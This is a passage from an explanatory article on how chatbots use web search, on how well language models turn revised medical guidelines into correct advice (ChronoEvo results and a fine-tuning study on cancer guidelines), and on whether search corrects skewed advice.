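| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Three of the models scored higher with search, while Claude, which searched most, scored slightly lower. The scores can't be used to rank the models because each row covers different messages. They may also understate the benefit of search, since some judges, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, were much older than the models and could mistake new facts for errors.

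The difference in how often OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.3-chat search the web seems to come more from training than from developers' instructions. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched on 634 of the 1,000 messages, compared with 478 when given GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's. Amani and colleagues also found that, in donated ChatGPT conversations, questions about health led to a search less often than questions about travel.

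A developer could make a chatbot search every time, but this adds expense and delay, and can make the chatbot less reliable on some questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on questions that have an answer, but worse at declining those that don't. The problem was greatest in models that reason at length and in long conversations, where one search tended to lead to more.

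### Finding the right guideline

Guan and colleagues tested whether search tools help answer their questions about changed medical guidelines. GPT-5 had earlier answered these questions from built-in knowledge. The researchers used two systems: ToolUniverse, which lets a model search medical databases and the web, and Biomni, an AI agent for biomedical research. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the change in percentage points in brackets. The last column covers the versions of the questions that ask about the older guideline.

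| Model and tools | Current guideline | Older guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9 (−1.20) | 30.9 (+3.58) |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2 (+1.10) | 29.6 (+2.21) |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3 (+5.60) | 51.9 (+14.14) |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6 (−3.15) | 43.6 (+5.89) |

Accuracy changed by between −3.15 and +14.14 points, but the largest gain was on questions about old guidelines, which few patients ask. On questions about current advice, the best of the four combinations removed about a quarter of GPT-5's errors, and two slightly reduced accuracy. The patient's chatbot would also have a harder search than in this test, where the questions name the guideline and its year.

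In one failure the researchers describe, the model was asked what a 2022 Spanish guideline recommends for follow-up after treatment for a rare tumour of the digestive tract. Its first search, of a guideline database, returned nothing. A web search then found the right guideline, but the model still answered incorrectly. The web search had also returned a 2023 guideline from one of the same Spanish groups, documents from 2016 and a European guideline.

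Guan and colleagues blame the conflicting documents. But the model may never have read the relevant recommendation. The search results in the published log are mostly titles and short summaries, which can leave out the recommendation even when the search finds the right page.

Models improved more when Bergamaschi and colleagues gave them the revised text directly, and GPT-4 also improved more when given the new hepatitis B guideline. Those tests used different questions and models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that search loses much of its potential benefit before the model reads the right passage.

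### Turning a new guideline into advice

Even with the right passage, a model can get the advice wrong. Zeng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 changes to medical recommendations. They extracted the changes from successive guidelines in the collection that Guan's team had built. Each prompt gave a model the topic, the old recommendation and a passage from the new guideline, with the years of both, and asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5 graded the answers on three measures:

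- **Recognition:** the answer reflects the main direction of the change.
- **Clinical correctness:** the answer is consistent with the new recommendation.
- **Full incorporation:** the answer includes every clinically important part of the change, such as the patients it applies to, the dose and the strength of the recommendation.

A revision from Guan's collection shows how these measures differ. In some people with rectal cancer, treatment before surgery leaves no detectable tumour. Doctors can then operate anyway or monitor the patient closely, an approach called "watch and wait". A Spanish guideline from 2021 reserved watch-and-wait for clinical trials and individually selected patients. The 2025 edition recommends that doctors present it as an option to anyone whose tumour has disappeared, if tests document this well, because the results are comparable to those of surgery.

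Here is how four invented answers would probably score:

| Answer | Recognises the change | Clinically correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch-and-wait is only for trials and a few selected patients. | No | No | No |
| Watch-and-wait is now an option after the first treatment. | Yes | No | No |
| Doctors may consider watch-and-wait if thorough tests find no remaining tumour. | Yes | Yes | No |
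| Doctors should present watch-and-wait as an option if thorough tests find no remaining tumour. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second answer is the most dangerous because it sounds up to date. Someone whose tumour had only shrunk might read it and put off an operation they need. The third answer is safe but weakens "should" to "may", so some patients might never hear about the option.

Zeng and colleagues tested 14 models, and all of them recognised far more changes than they fully incorporated. The table shows some of the results in percent.

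| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |

The middle column probably matters most to a patient. Even with the relevant passage in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the test, gave advice that conflicted with the new guideline about 8% of the time. Larger models did better overall, but the gap between recognising a change and fully incorporating it hardly narrowed within any model family.

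The gap was especially wide when a guideline replaced one recommendation with another, as in the patient's case. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of these replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1%. However, there were only 73 replacements, and the overall differences between kinds of change were not statistically significant.

Most of the incomplete answers did not repeat the old advice. Qwen3-4B failed to incorporate the change fully in 41.5% of its answers, but it kept outdated content in only 5.9% of all answers and mixed incompatible old and new advice in 4.5%. Together, those two groups make up at most about a quarter of the incomplete answers. Common errors included leaving out a condition, giving the wrong strength of recommendation, and applying the advice to the wrong group of patients.

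The researchers then explicitly told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence over the old recommendation. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of answers that fully incorporated the new evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. Most of the incomplete answers had a problem other than outdated content.

Part of that problem may come from the test itself. The prompt asked for a direct and concise recommendation, but an answer counted as full incorporation only if it included every important detail. Answers were also less likely to be complete when the new recommendation was long, which is consistent with models omitting details to be brief. However, two surgeons who reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those also clinically wrong.

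ChronoEvo is weaker evidence on whether a model will use a new page over what it learned in training. The test put the old recommendation in the prompt, so a model that repeated it may have copied it from there. The patient's chatbot would have learned the old recommendation from thousands of pages, and that repetition can make it harder to override. A chatbot might therefore repeat old advice more often in a real conversation than in this test.

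### Updating the weights instead

A developer could avoid all four steps by training the model on the new guideline. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with American guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN).

One guideline change described in the study concerns thyroid cancer that surgeons can't fully remove and that is invading nearby structures or growing quickly after an operation. The last 2024 edition of the NCCN guideline did not explicitly tell doctors to start treatment at once, so a doctor might first have ordered a radioactive iodine scan and waited for the result. The first 2025 edition says that immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment may be best. A chatbot that still treated the scan as a necessary first step could delay treatment while the cancer spread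 towards the windpipe. This example illustrates the risk and is not one of the study's test results.

The training worked as follows:

1. The researchers took current recommendations from the guidelines and asked Qwen3-4B whether each was correct.
2. When the model rejected a recommendation, they asked for its own alternative and an explanation of the difference.
3. Another model turned these contrasts into patient cases, and clinical experts reviewed a sample.
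4. They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,530 examples, in one of four question formats.

The best format was one that medical schools use, in which several similar cases share a list of possible answers. The model has to match each patient to the right answer, so it has to learn how the cases differ.

The researchers compared this training with two retrieval methods, which add guideline text to the prompt, and two editing methods for changing specific facts. The first test was to identify the stage of a patient's cancer, which helps determine treatment. The second, HealthBench Professional, covers a broad range of questions from clinicians, so a lower score suggests damage to other abilities.

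| Method | Cancer staging, % correct | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6 | 0.247 |
| Further training, best format | 64.8 | 0.263 |
| Further training, other formats | 61.5 to 62.7 | 0.237 to 0.253 |
| Retrieval, basic | 59.6 | 0.177 |
| Retrieval, CARE | 60.0 | 0.195 |
| Editing, RECIPE | 63.8 | 0.099 |
| Editing, AlphaEdit | 57.9 | 0.087 |

Further training in the best format gave the largest gain on staging with no sign of broader damage. The same format was best in a repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Both editing methods cut the HealthBench score by more than half. Retrieval lowered it too, but that harm disappears when the developer removes the added text. The basic retrieval method inserted three passages for each question, which may have distracted a small model. A chatbot that searched only when necessary might avoid some of this distraction.

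Some of the staging gain could reflect practice with cancer cases rather than learning new rules. The test cases come from an American cancer registry whose data end in 2023, before changes such as the January 2025 lung cancer staging rules, although physicians checked the cases against current guidelines.

The training took little computing power. The best training set contained about 1.7 million tokens, and going through it three times used about 5 million, less than a millionth of the 10 trillion or more in Claude Opus 5's training text. But the examples covered only cancer, the model was far smaller than Claude, and experts had to help check the examples. Search, by contrast, takes little preparation but uses extra computation for every question that needs it. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT's searches returned an average of 43 web addresses per message.

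The main argument for search is that it is faster than training. A chatbot can read a guideline on the day a society publishes it, whereas a developer who wants to train a model on it has to prepare examples, train the model, test it and release it. Huang and colleagues do not report how long their process took. The NCCN issues four to six versions of its guideline for the most common type of lung cancer every year, so a developer would have to repeat the work every two or three months to keep up with that one disease.

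The same study shows how quickly a test can go out of date. MedGUIDE is based on 2024 guidelines, and its answer key was still correct for only 43.8% of its lung cancer questions under the newest edition. The model's score on those questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2% after training in the best format, so a developer who relied on MedGUIDE might have concluded that the update had failed.

The two methods can also work together. Further training could teach a model the guidelines people ask about most, while search covers rarer subjects and anything published since the last update.

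### Whether search corrects skewed advice

Search is a less obvious remedy for the baker, because no updated guideline replaces the advice to expand. It might still help by showing the model a range of views. If 70% of web pages for bakers contain advice to expand and 30% contain advice to stay small, as in the earlier example, ten pages chosen at random would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of including at least one with advice to stay small.

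However, Amani and colleagues found that ten websites supplied 21% of all the search results ChatGPT received in real conversations and 32% of Grok's. From these results, the models tended to cite the more popular sites. If those sites mostly repeat the usual advice about growth, search could give the baker the same answer as before, now with citations that make it look better supported.

The wording of a question can also bias the search. In the donated conversations, chatbots took most of the words in their first search queries from the conversation. A baker who asks how to expand will probably get pages about expanding, and would have a better chance of finding arguments for and against it by asking whether to expand.

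The popular sites differ, though. Reddit and YouTube were among the leading sources for ChatGPT and Grok, and a discussion forum like Reddit may be one of the few places where owners of small bakeries explain why they stayed small. Neither site appeared in Claude's results, while DeepSeek often drew on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Because chatbots search different parts of the web, a second chatbot may give the baker a more independent opinion with search on than off.

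Search seems more promising for correcting a wrong assumption about the user's country. Amani and colleagues found that when a chatbot searched repeatedly for one answer, its queries became more specific about places, dates and names. A Canadian taxpayer who had mentioned Ontario earlier might therefore get Canadian rules. But if the user never mentioned a country, a chatbot that assumed American rules applied could search for those and find plenty of pages confirming them.

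This study examined how chatbots search and cite, but not whether search made skewed advice better or worse. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the paired bakery example described earlier with search on and off.
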